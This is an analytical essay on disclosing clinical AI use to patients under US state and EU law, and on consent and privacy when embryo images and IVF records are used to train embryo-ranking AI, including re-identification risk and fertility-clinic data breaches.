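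Most patients want to know when AI is used in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of respondents thought it very or extremely important for a provider to tell them. Pew also asked a half sample of 1,737 people about particular tasks, and 81 per cent wanted to know about AI that analyses scans, 72 per cent about AI that takes notes and 56 per cent about AI that schedules appointments. These figures support giving patients a notice, but they don't show that people would read one, and saying yes in a survey takes no effort. Sixty-three per cent also wanted more say over whether providers use AI, while 21 per cent were comfortable with the say they had.

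In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 per cent of doctors used at least one of 17 listed AI applications. The association's announcement, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, said that 81 per cent of physicians use AI in their practices. The full report describes that figure as "any awareness or use", and it includes another 9 per cent who were uncertain which applications their practice offered. The association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, and 1,342 of them answered this question.

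The gap between 16 and 81 per cent does not show how many patients are unaware that AI is used in their care, because one survey counts patients and the other counts doctors. A doctor who uses AI once a month counts as much as one who uses it on every patient. The most common use, reported by 39 per cent of doctors, was summarising medical research, which patients may not regard as AI in their own care. Only 17 per cent used AI to assist diagnosis. If those doctors had average workloads and used it on one patient in ten, it would affect fewer than 2 per cent of patients.

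Comparing the surveys also introduces errors in the other direction. Pew asked about any provider at any time, so a person who has seen many doctors has had many chances to encounter AI. Hospitals also run software that doctors may not think of as theirs. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that 71 per cent of American hospitals had predictive AI in their record systems in 2024. The 46 per cent who answered "not sure" are better evidence that patients don't know whether AI is used in their care than any difference between the surveys' results.

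The association asked doctors to rank seven kinds of regulation by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Clear rules on liability came first, requirements for consent came sixth, and requirements to tell patients came last. This doesn't show that doctors oppose telling patients, because a rule meant to benefit patients could easily do nothing for doctors' confidence in a tool.

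### Whether disclosure lowers trust

Patients seem to mind slightly when they learn that AI wrote a message. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. They read replies, written by either a doctor or ChatGPT, to invented questions about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer. Some replies had a label saying that a human or AI wrote them, which could be false, and others had no label.

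Participants preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, whatever the label. Labelling a reply as AI lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no label, and by 0.13 compared with a human label. About 78 per cent were still satisfied with replies labelled as AI, compared with 81 per cent for unlabelled replies. The seriousness of the question made no significant difference. Replies labelled as human and unlabelled replies scored about the same, which suggests that people assume a human author unless told otherwise.

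Two other experiments found that merely mentioning AI lowers people's opinion of a doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. Willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 out of 5 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.32 when it said the doctor used AI for administration, and 3.16 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis.

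*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025), an experiment with 1,762 American adults, found a larger drop. On a scale from 0 to 1, the intention to see a doctor was 0.50 when the description did not mention AI, 0.34 when the doctor used it moderately and 0.30 when the doctor used it extensively. It was 0.63 when the description said the doctor did not use AI. The wording probably explains part of the drop, because the description gave ChatGPT as its example of AI. Readers may have pictured a doctor typing symptoms into a public chatbot rather than using cleared software that marks shadows on an X-ray.

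Telling patients more about how the doctor uses AI can reduce the loss of trust. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye doctor. Trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when software only highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In another experiment with 570 people, this gap disappeared when the doctor examined the images before seeing the software's suggestion. Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly between the two kinds of software in either experiment.

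These results matter to the dispute over what a reasonable patient would want to know. Some lawyers say that information is material if it would change many patients' decisions. Hatherley replied in 2024 that there was no evidence that people avoid doctors who use algorithms. The two American experiments on choosing a doctor now provide some, although the doctors were imaginary. The experiments don't affect Hatherley's other reply, that doctors' duty to disclose can't depend on patients' prejudices. In a homophobic society, for example, patients might refuse a doctor they learned was gay. But unlike a doctor's sexuality, the software affects the diagnosis.

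Lower trust is therefore a good reason to explain who makes the decision rather than to say nothing, since a silent hospital would keep patients' trust only because they didn't know something they cared about. None of these experiments tested how people react when they find out later that a hospital hadn't told them about the AI, so the results don't show whether secrecy damages trust more than disclosure does.

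### Matching the duty to the tool

Several recent proposals make the duty to notify patients depend on the tool. Mello and her co-authors, as Ashoo quotes them, base it on how serious the physical risk is and on whether patients have a "meaningful opportunity to exercise agency", meaning that they could do something in response. They oppose disclosing every tool because that could overwhelm patients and erode trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. Some guidance also considers the work of informing patients. Rose, who discusses this guidance in an article by Kusterbeck, would involve patients more as the risk rises, but warns that long consent procedures can get in the way of care.

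A clinic might use a scheduling model to predict which patients will miss appointments, so that it can double-book their slots. The physical risk is usually low. A patient who is told about the model can do little beyond asking for a different time, and the information would rarely change a decision about treatment. The test Mello and her colleagues propose would probably not require a notice, although 56 per cent of Pew's respondents wanted one. The model could still be unfair, since Hatherley cites research in which software that allocates medical resources favoured white patients. A patient can't see such a pattern in her own waiting time, so the clinic should check for it. A public list of the software it uses would satisfy many of the 56 per cent at little cost.

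A scan-reading aid such as the one in Leeds carries more risk, because a radiologist who relies on it may miss a tumour. Patients can also act on a notice by asking for a second opinion or a reading without the software. It is therefore reasonable to notify them before the scan, tell them that a radiologist makes the decision, and give a contact for anyone who objects. Separate consent seems excessive. In the study by Seah and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate with the software, so a patient who refuses may get a worse reading and should know that. The answer changes if no doctor reads the image. In 2018 the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician's interpretation. Both Cohen's comparison with a substitute surgeon and the weak right to refuse apply in that case.

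A message drafted by AI is harder to classify. If a nurse checks a reply about a repeat prescription, the physical risk is small, and the patient may not need to do anything. But the patient reads the words herself and probably believes her clinician chose them. Truthfulness is the better reason for a notice here, and the Duke experiment suggests that a notice has little downside. The label most often ranked first in that experiment, by 33 per cent of people, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That isn't quite honest if the software wrote the message and the doctor changed a word or two. "AI drafted this reply and Dr. T. checked it" would be more accurate, though patients might like it less. A patient who wants to avoid AI can telephone instead.

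In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, the most common way to get consent for AI note-taking was for the clinician to ask aloud at the start of the visit. Nearly all the patients said that where the audio goes and who can access it mattered to their decision. Doctors often struggle to answer those questions, according to *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, and some didn't mention the tool at all in certain visits. Recording is also the basis of separate legal claims in the Ohio and Pennsylvania suits.

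### Disclosure laws in American states

No federal law requires a notice for every use of AI in care, so patients' right to be told depends on the state. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 29 became law in 20 states, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Many of them concern chatbots or insurers.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI, which produces new text, speech or images, to communicate with patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a statement that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The law exempts administrative messages, such as those about appointments and bills, and any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. The exemption for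 reviewed messages gives clinics a good reason to check them, but patients cannot tell how carefully anyone did so.

SB 1188, one of two Texas laws on telling patients about AI, covers practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record. They must review the records that the AI creates and tell patients that they use it, but the law does not say how to tell patients, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*. Practitioners who don't comply face financial penalties, and repeat offenders can lose their licence (TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*).

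The other Texas law, HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies when providers use AI "in relation to health care service or treatment". Providers must give clear notice in plain language no later than the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice can be a link to a web page, according to the text in FindLaw's *Disclosure to Consumers*. The law's scope is uncertain. The law firm Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" and expects the authorities to require a notice that the patient is interacting with AI. On that reading, software that only the radiologist sees might fall outside HB 149, although SB 1188 would still cover it.

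Utah requires licensed professionals, including doctors, to tell patients when they are interacting with generative AI in a high-risk exchange, such as one that gives personal medical advice. Mental health chatbots must also identify themselves as AI, PYMNTS reports. Neither rule covers AI tools that patients don't interact with.

Illinois and Nevada mainly restrict the use of AI in mental health care. Illinois prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions, with some exemptions, and Nevada bars companies from offering AI as professional mental health care, according to Fenwick's *The New Regulatory Reality for AI in Healthcare*. Illinois is unusual in also requiring consent. A therapist who records or transcribes a session must get the client's written consent before using AI to help.

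### The EU AI Act and national law

The EU's AI Act also ties disclosure to direct contact with AI. Since 2 August 2026, its Article 50 has required companies to design systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement doesn't cover a scan-reading aid, because the aid doesn't interact with the patient.

Most of the Act's stricter duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, and AI for purposes listed in the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Developers must manage risks, document the system and give hospitals instructions. Hospitals must follow those instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and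 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The postponement has a limited effect on disclosure, because the Act will require hospitals to tell people about a high-risk system that helps make decisions about them only if the system is on the list of purposes. The right to an explanation is limited in the same way. A patient sorted by emergency triage software should therefore get a notice from December 2027. Someone whose X-ray is analysed by ordinary scan-reading software will have no right to one under the Act, even after August 2028. Hannah van Kolfschooten, a health lawyer at the University of Basel, considers the Act too general to create or enforce patients' rights, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *How can radiology protect patients’ rights in era of AI?*.

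Member states can go further. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 gives patients a right to know whenever providers use AI in their care, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* explains. The table shows which laws would probably require a notice for each of the three tools.

| | Scheduling model | Scan-reading aid | Drafted message that a clinician reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | No | No, because of the review |
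| Texas | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| Utah | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Only if patients talk to it | No | Probably not |
| Italy | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

A hospital group with clinics in Texas and California could therefore have to label messages in one state but not the other, even though the same software drafted them. None of the laws in the table gives the patient a right to refuse the software. A Texas hospital could meet the deadline by sending a patient a link to a web page on the morning of her scan.

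## Consent to the use of embryo images and IVF records

Asking permission to reuse an embryo image is harder than asking to reuse a chest X-ray, because an embryo image may concern several people. Some developers of embryo-ranking tools have used images with patients' written consent, and others have used them without asking anyone.

### What a training set contains

Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues built the first version of iDAScore, an embryo-ranking tool that a later randomised trial compared with embryologists, using 2011 to 2019 data from 18 clinics around the world (*Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence*, 2022). The team came from Vitrolife, which makes the incubators the clinics used, from Harrison AI, which co-founded Annalise.ai, and from Aarhus University in Denmark.

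Each embryo's images were linked to a record and labelled by whether an ultrasound scan after seven weeks showed a heartbeat. The incubator's camera photographed the embryo every 11 to 15 minutes on average, and the model used one frame an hour, for a total of 128, ending on the sixth day. The record usually gave the woman's age, the method of fertilisation and whether the clinic had frozen the embryo, and sometimes an embryologist's measurements or a chromosome test. The model learned from the images alone, and the team used the record to check how well it worked for different groups.

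| What happened to the embryo | Embryos | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred, heartbeat seen | 4,337 | Success |
| Transferred, no heartbeat | 10,307 | Failure |
| Discarded by the laboratory | 101,188 | Failure |
| Frozen, no outcome yet | 23,002 | Left out |
| Several transferred, only some with a heartbeat | 754 | Left out |

The first three rows add up to the 115,832 embryos in the dataset, which is roughly 20,000 treatment cycles at the average of 5.7 embryos per cycle. Only 14,644 of the embryos had a known outcome from a transfer. The other 87 per cent were never transferred, so their labels are assumptions.

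The team included the discarded embryos because a fully automatic tool has to recognise poor embryos as well as rank good ones. A tool trained without them would need an embryologist to remove the unsuitable embryos first. In a preliminary experiment, adding the discarded embryos hardly changed how well the model ranked transferred embryos, with an AUC of 0.687 compared with 0.686, but it raised the AUC across all embryos from 0.907 to 0.954.

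*A novel system based on artificial intelligence for predicting blastocyst viability* (Enatsu, Miyatsuka and colleagues, 2022) describes FiTTE, a Japanese tool that combines embryo images with the woman's age, hormone levels, pregnancy history, weight, blood pressure and thickness of the womb lining. Adding these records to the images raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.71, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 1,358 cases had all the data, so the study may have missed a real benefit. Even so, this result is a weak reason to collect a woman's weight and blood pressure along with her embryo's picture.

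Berntsen and colleagues suggest that later versions of iDAScore could also use patients' diagnoses, demographic details and genetic test results. Permission to use images and age would not obviously cover those.

### Whose data these are

*Regulatory issues*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains that information about a living person is personal data and information about a dead person is not, although genetic information has made the distinction less clear. An embryo is not a person in English law, so it has no data rights, but its image can still be a living person's personal data.

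The woman in treatment has the clearest claim to be asked for consent. While the image is in her file, it reveals something about her health and treatment, and the outcome label describes an event in her body. Her partner has a weaker claim if his sperm made the embryo, because sperm affects how an embryo develops and the file may contain his diagnosis. Removing his details would protect most of his privacy, but he might still object to a company profiting from images of his embryos.

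Egg donors are easy to overlook because they are not the patients in treatment. The iDAScore dataset included embryos from donated eggs. In a Mexican study by Chavez-Badiola, Flores-Saiffe Farias and colleagues, *Predicting pregnancy test results after embryo transfer by image feature extraction* (2020), at least 33 of 221 embryos came from donated eggs. The clinic learns something about the donor's fertility, as well as the recipient's, from the outcome of such a transfer. Donors' interests in their data can outlast the donation, as a 2024 High Court case illustrates. Medical Law Reports Plus lists the issues in *Wessex Fertility Ltd v University Southampton Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* as including an egg donor's consent, a DNA sample, the processing of personal data and the right to private life.

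The child's position is the least settled. Most of the 4,337 transfers that produced a heartbeat probably led to a birth, and the oldest of those children are now in their mid-teens. The film shows the first days of development of a person who is now living, but whether it is that person's personal data depends on whether anyone can still link the two. A clinic that keeps the birth record with the film can. Parents would normally decide for a young child, but the first of these children will turn 18 in about 2029 and could then make requests of their own.

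### The dispute over embryos' genetic data

Some UK patients have used data protection law to obtain their embryos' genetic data. Fertility clinics may check whether an embryo has the wrong number of chromosomes, and laboratories now often do this by sequencing its genome. BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* reports that patients have requested these data and sent them to American companies for polygenic scoring, which adds up many small genetic effects to estimate traits or disease risks. One company, Herasight, charges $50,000 to assess any number of embryos, according to Femtech World's *UK couples exploiting legal loophole to rank embryos*.

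The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, holds that polygenic testing of embryos is unlawful and that clinics may not choose an embryo based on the results. It is less clear whether patients have a right to their embryos' data. In BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*, the founder of Avenues, a London clinic, describes two patients who obtained the raw data from the laboratory. She says the laboratory would have broken the law by refusing.

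In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, has since taken the opposite view. He argues that data about an embryo are not the patient's personal data if nobody can lawfully use them to make treatment decisions, so data protection law gives no right of access. *PGT-P in the UK*, a reply in BioNews, points out that neither the courts nor the data protection regulator has given definitive guidance. It also questions whether a limit on clinical use can remove a right of access.

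Thompson's test, which depends on what a doctor may do with the information, is hard to reconcile with the definition of personal data, which covers information relating to an identifiable living person. But the two sides would probably agree about images. Clinics can lawfully use embryos' appearance to decide which one to transfer, so an image linked to a patient's file would be her personal data even under Thompson's test. She could therefore ask for copies of the images, including films of discarded embryos, and ask which companies had received them.

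One partner's request for embryo data can affect the other. An embryo's genome contains half of each genetic parent's DNA, so a woman who obtains it also learns about her partner's or donor's genes. The GDPR says that the right to a copy of one's data must not adversely affect other people's rights, which gives a laboratory some reason to check with the partner before releasing the genome. An embryo image reveals far less about the partner or donor.

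### Where research ethics and fertility law stop

The American Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual, which excludes an embryo in a laboratory dish, so ethics boards consider only the adults. If researchers use only stored images, their project resembles any other study of old records, and the board can often waive consent.

In the UK, a clinic needs written consent from both people whose egg and sperm made an embryo before it can store the embryo or give it to researchers. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act has no comparable rule for a film of the embryo, so a company may not need either person's consent to use a five-day film if the clinic has made the data anonymous.

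The treatment record has more protection. The HFEA has kept a statutory register of all fertility treatments and their outcomes since 1991 (HFEA, 2026). The Act restricts the disclosure of information that identifies patients, and regulations from 2010 set conditions for sharing it with researchers. Each partner states separately on the HFEA's consent forms whether researchers may have identifying information about them. This arrangement is the closest precedent for embryo images, though it does not cover non-identifying data.

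Another gap concerns software that predicts genetic results from images. Thompson quotes a licence condition for testing programmes that involve a biopsy, in which the laboratory removes cells from the embryo. The condition forbids transferring an embryo that has undergone a genetic test the HFEA has not authorised. *AI prediction models based on time-lapse imaging for good embryos*, a 2026 Japanese study, trained a model on 1,645 embryos to predict from time-lapse images whether the chromosomes are normal. The model needs no biopsy, so the condition does not clearly apply to it. Couples who allowed the use of their embryos' images may not have expected anyone to draw genetic conclusions from the images.

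### What published studies did

The permission behind embryo datasets varies widely. In the Korean study *Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested a model trained on images from seven clinics, whose ethics boards had all waived consent. They then asked 61 embryologists to rank embryos with and without the model's help. The embryologists had to give informed consent to take part, but nobody sought consent from the patients whose embryos they ranked.

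A Thai hospital's board also waived consent because the study was retrospective and used the records anonymously (Onthuam, Charnpinyo and colleagues, 2025, *Combined Input Deep Learning Pipeline for Embryo Selection for In Vitro Fertilization*). In the Mexican study by Chavez-Badiola and colleagues, patients had signed consent forms for treatment and for research use of the images. The paper's ethics statement does not mention the egg donors. The researchers did not release the data publicly because doing so could compromise the participants' consent, but other researchers can request them.

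The Japanese clinic in the study by Enatsu and colleagues obtained patients' written consent to research use before their treatment, and later posted information about the study and an opt-out button on its website. The clinic then sent the data, with identities removed, to a company called NextGeM. The images went back to January 2011, so some patients would have had to revisit the website years after their treatment to learn about the study.

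Ethics approval can cover data from many places. *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* (Wygocki, Gilewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 embryologists with EMBRYOAID, a model trained on 86,000 embryos from more than 70 centres. A board at the Medical University of Bialystok in Poland approved the study, whose test images came from clinics in Europe, Latin America and Asia. *Artificial intelligence models and combined scoring approaches for endometrial receptivity assessment* (Bornaun, 2026) describes a smaller Turkish project. Two hospitals' ethics committees approved its use of 230 embryo images and 169 ultrasound images of the womb lining.

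| Study | Source of the data | Size | Permission or review reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berntsen and colleagues | 18 clinics worldwide | 115,832 embryos | De-identified; exempt from notification to Denmark's national ethics committee |
| Kim and colleagues | 7 Korean clinics | 2,555 images | Consent waived |
| Onthuam and colleagues | 1 Thai hospital | 1,194 images | Consent waived |
| Chavez-Badiola and colleagues | 2 Mexican centres | 221 embryos | Patients consented to research use of images |
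| Enatsu and colleagues | 1 Japanese clinic | 19,342 images from 9,961 patients | Written consent before treatment, then an opt-out page |
| Wygocki and colleagues | More than 70 centres | 86,000 embryos | One university board approved the comparison study |
| Bornaun | 2 Turkish hospitals | 230 embryo images | Two ethics committees approved; data anonymised |

Berntsen and colleagues do not report obtaining consent from patients, although some of the 18 clinics may have asked their own patients. A waiver of consent is easier to defend for treatments that took place years ago than for new ones. Unlike emergency patients, who may be too ill to read a form, IVF patients visit a clinic repeatedly and sign several forms before treatment begins. The Japanese clinic obtained written consent from almost 10,000 patients, so it is hard to argue that asking for consent is impracticable.

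Once an embryo dataset is public, nobody can trace every copy. Researchers at Nantes University Hospital in France have published 704 time-lapse videos of embryos, and an Austrian team has published 2,344 images of embryos at about day five. Such datasets usually come with a copyright licence, which sets out whether users must credit the source and whether they may use the images commercially. The people who compiled the data grant this licence, so it is not evidence of what the patients agreed to. A company that finds a dataset licensed for commercial use would still need to check the original consent or the ethics board's decision.

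### Norms for embryo data

There has been little discussion of consent to training AI on embryo images. Koplin, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment*, survey the ethical issues and consider whether patients should consent to the use of AI tools, but not whether they should consent to the reuse of their data in training. The norms that follow extend existing guidance on fertility treatment and health data.

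**Consent to data use should be separate from consent to treatment.** The strongest support comes from *Informed consent in assisted reproduction* (2023), an ethics opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM). It distinguishes consent to care from consent to research, because research aims at knowledge and may not benefit the participant. It also recommends that clinics present choices about unused embryos separately from the rest of the consent process. The opinion does not cover images, data reuse or AI, but the same reasoning applies to them. ASRM warns that patients may see consent forms as a formality they must complete to get treatment, so a sentence about AI training in the treatment form would be poor evidence of a free choice. Clinics should tell patients that refusing data use will not affect their treatment.

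Clinics should ask for consent from everyone whose egg or sperm made the embryo, the woman who carries it, and anyone else whose details are in the linked record. This would be better than asking both partners, which is the UK rule for embryo research. If a couple uses donor sperm, the male partner has no genetic link to the embryo, and the clinic could leave his details out. In some female couples, one woman provides the egg and the other carries the pregnancy, so the data concern both of them directly.

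**The consent form should state any commercial use.** *Artificial Intelligence in Routine IVF Practice*, a 2025 review, says that patients need to understand how developers will use their data, including for commercial development, and their rights to access, correct and withdraw it. It finds that current consent processes often lack the necessary detail. In *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, an interviewee explains that the local hospital keeps ownership of its images and may license them, de-identified, to train a commercial partner's AI. Patients will not learn of such an agreement unless the clinic tells them. Tiered consent, with a separate box for commercial use, would let patients refuse only that use.

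**Permission should cover embryos that the clinic never transfers.** A form that mentions only "your embryo" could make a couple think of the one that became their child, but most of the iDAScore images came from embryos that laboratories discarded. People may feel differently about the two. Koplin and colleagues note that some philosophers think embryos have moral or symbolic value even though they lack the status of persons. Letting couples refuse would do little harm to the tool. Even if every couple withheld images of discarded embryos, the preliminary iDAScore experiment suggests that the tool would rank transferable embryos about as well. It would get worse at identifying poor ones, but embryologists can do that themselves.

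Clinics should inform donors about AI training. This is simple for new donors, who already sign forms when they donate. Past donors are harder to inform, since a letter may be unwelcome to someone who donated 15 years ago and has not told their family. Leaving out all embryos from past donations would avoid the intrusion, but in the Mexican study it would have removed about 15 per cent of the data. A tool trained without such embryos would also need separate testing on patients who use donated eggs. Whether de-identification alone would protect donors depends on how easily someone could trace the images back to them.

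### A couple who disagree or separate

Suppose a couple has six embryos. The clinic transfers one, freezes two and discards three, and the transfer leads to a birth. A company wants to use films of all six embryos to train a ranking tool. The woman agrees and her partner refuses.

If the partners disagree, the clinic could follow the woman's answer, on the grounds that she is the main patient and the films are in her file. It can't share only her part, since an image can't be divided between them. It could instead treat either partner's refusal as final, which would lose some data. If 89.1 per cent of people agree, as at the Dutch hospital that asked its patients for broad consent, and partners decide independently, both will agree in about 79 per cent of couples. Partners tend to think alike, so the real figure would probably be between 79 and 89 per cent.

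If either partner refuses, a couple's embryo images should be left out of the training set. Natallie Evans, a British woman, stored six embryos with her partner before cancer treatment that left her unable to produce eggs. After they separated he withdrew his consent, and in 2007 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the UK law that prevented her from using them. He had a strong objection, because he would have become a father against his will, but she lost her only chance of having a genetically related child. Both partners have much less at stake when the dispute is over images. Leaving the images out doesn't affect the couple's treatment, and the partner who agreed can still support research in other ways.

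Asking both partners also gives one a chance to pressure the other. ASRM says that clinics may need to do more to ensure informed consent when a patient could be under pressure from a partner or family. A clinic could ask each person separately, online or in a private appointment, and record only whether the couple's images are available. The clinic would then not need to tell either partner who had refused, although the one who agreed could work it out.

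Suppose a couple consents, then separates, and one partner withdraws two years later. As with an X-ray, the withdrawal may come too late to change a model that the company has already trained. A promise that either partner can withdraw alone is therefore only useful if the form explains this limit. The form should also say what happens if one partner dies, because the dead person's data protection rights end but the survivor's continue.

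The two frozen embryos have no outcome yet, like the 23,002 that Berntsen and colleagues left out. If the couple separates and asks the clinic to discard them, a later dataset might label them as failures, although they may have been healthy. Clinics should record why they discarded an embryo, so that the tool is not trained to reject good embryos because a couple separated. But the reason is sensitive information about the couple, and the company needs to know only that it should ignore those two films.

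## Privacy of embryo images and IVF records

Leaving embryo films out of a dataset protects couples who refuse consent, but the privacy of couples whose films are included depends on how hard it is to link a film to them. The image contains very little that an outsider could use to identify a couple, and most of the risk comes from the treatment record attached to it.

### Whether an embryo image can identify anyone

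Unlike a chest X-ray, an embryo image shows no anatomy that a person keeps for life. An embryo on its fifth day is a ball of perhaps 100 or 200 cells, with no face, bones or fingerprints, so an attacker can't look for the same features in a photograph of the parents or the child.

Software can recognise embryos over a few hours, which can help laboratories catch the occasional mix-up. Monash IVF, an Australian provider, disclosed in April 2025 that a woman in Brisbane had given birth to another couple's child, according to The Queenslander's *Monash IVF reveals hackers stole sensitive patient data* (2026). Hammer, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to avoid human error in identifying embryos*, built a system to prevent such errors on 4,889 time-lapse films from a Boston hospital. It scored each embryo with two networks the team had already developed to judge embryos'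 growth and quality. An algorithm then turned the scores for all of a patient's embryos into a 12-character key that identified the whole set.

The team tested the software on 400 other patients, each with 2 to 12 embryos. The software made a key from images taken about 65 hours after fertilisation, then had to pick out the same patient from a group of eight using images taken about five hours later. The team repeated the test on the fifth day, again with images five hours apart, and drew new groups of eight for each of three rounds. The software identified the right patient every time, compared with the one in eight expected from guessing.

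That score excludes cases in which the software could not reach a consistent decision, and the team did not report how many there were. Mass General's summary, *AI System 100% Accurate in Tracking Identity of IVF Embryos*, doesn't mention the exclusion. All the images also came from one clinic and one type of incubator.

Groups of eight are realistic for a laboratory but too small to show how well matching would work in a large dataset. Finding no errors among 400 patients is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75 per cent. Each group contained seven wrong candidates, so the chance that any one of them looks like a better match than the right patient could be as high as 0.1 per cent. In a dataset of 20,000 treatment cycles, roughly the size of iDAScore's, about 20 wrong candidates could then rank ahead of the right patient.

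The software compared two images of the same embryos, and the study doesn't show that anyone could trace an image to the parents. To do that with this method, an attacker would need a second image that already had a name on it. Such images exist because clinics often give patients a picture of their embryo and some patients post it online. If a film of that embryo were in a public dataset, matching the two might connect the patient's name to her record. No published study appears to have tested this, or whether software could trace an embryo to its parents without a second image.

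The incubator can also print identifying details on the picture. Hammer and colleagues cropped each frame from 250 × 250 to 210 × 210 pixels to remove the time stamps and any other identifiers. This cropping is much easier than removing printed text from an X-ray, where the text may overlap the anatomy.

### How the linked record singles out a patient

A clinic that collects eggs from 600 women a year over 300 working days averages two a day. This is a realistic size, since Monash IVF performs about 20,000 treatments a year at 23 clinics, an average of about 870 each, and some of those use frozen embryos without egg collection.

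Suppose, for simplicity, that there are two collections every day, no woman has more than one in the year, and the patients' ages are spread evenly from 26 to 45. Someone who knows the clinic, the date and a woman's age will find only her record unless the other patient that day is the same age, which has a 5 per cent chance. The table shows how this changes when the clinic gives less precise dates and ages.

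| Details left in the record | Average number of women who fit, including her | Chance that she is the only one |
|---|---|---|
| Exact date, exact age | 1.05 | 95% |
| Exact date, five-year age band | 1.25 | 75% |
| Month, exact age | 3.5 | 8% |
| Month, five-year age band | 13 | Almost none |
| Year, exact age | 31 | Almost none |
| Year, five-year age band | 151 | Almost none |

Changing the date protects privacy much more than changing the age. If a clinic uses age bands but publishes exact dates, three in four women still have a record that matches no one else's, so the bands give little protection.

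*Deep learning applications for human embryo assessment using time-lapse imaging* (AlSaad, Abusarhan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies whose patients were between 18 and 52. A 52-year-old could easily be the only patient of that age at her clinic all year, so her age would need to be recorded in a wide band such as "45 and over". Removing the clinic's name from the file may do little to hide it, because 36 of the 77 studies in the review used a single clinic, which readers can often guess from where the researchers work.

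The table also overstates how well rounding to the month protects women who had a baby. After a transfer without freezing, birth usually comes about 266 days after egg collection, so anyone who knows the child's birthday can estimate the month of treatment. Thirty per cent of the transferred embryos in the iDAScore data produced a heartbeat. At that rate, only about five of the 13 women who share a month and an age band would share a successful outcome. Freezing breaks the link between the birthday and the month of egg collection, because the transfer may happen months or years later.

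Other details also reduce the number of possible matches. If one in ten patients uses donated eggs, a relative who knows that a woman did so could often pick her out of the 13. Repeated treatment can also help identify a patient, because a code that links a woman's three cycles shows the gaps between them, and few patients will share the same pattern.

Ranking tools need few of these details. The model needs the number of hours since fertilisation, which the film supplies, but not the calendar date. Five-year age bands are enough to check how well a tool works for different groups. The clinic could therefore publish only the year and an age band, with almost no effect on the tool's performance. American rules are looser, since a limited data set under HIPAA may keep full dates and exact ages. Such a data set could leave 95 per cent of the women in this example as the only one with their combination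 of details.

### What exposure would reveal

An IVF record can show which partner is infertile and why. It may also show failed transfers, a miscarriage, the use of donated eggs or sperm, and the results of genetic tests on the couple or their embryos.

Employers could learn from an IVF record that a woman is trying to have a child. Hew, Kutuk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in IVF Laboratories*, warn that insurers with access to processed health data could exclude people at higher risk. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers and most employers from using a person's genetic information against them, and it expressly includes the genetic information of embryos that the person legally holds. The Act does not cover life insurance.

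The people most affected by a leak of donor conception records may never have seen them. A child may learn that the father who raised them is not their genetic father, and a donor may hear from a family they did not expect to meet. A leak could also seriously harm patients who have kept their treatment secret from relatives, perhaps because their religion opposes IVF.

The United States blocked a Chinese company from buying an IVF clinic in San Diego because it regarded the clinic's data as a national security issue, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site.

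### Breaches at fertility providers

In January 2025 attackers broke into the systems of Genea, which runs 19 fertility clinics in Australia. They took about 940 gigabytes of data, according to Information Age's *Stolen Genea IVF patient data hits dark web*, and published patient records on the dark web. Cross reports in *Genea Fertility cyber attack* that the attackers published up to 700 gigabytes and that the extortion group Termite claimed responsibility. The records included names, addresses, dates of birth, diagnoses and treatment details.

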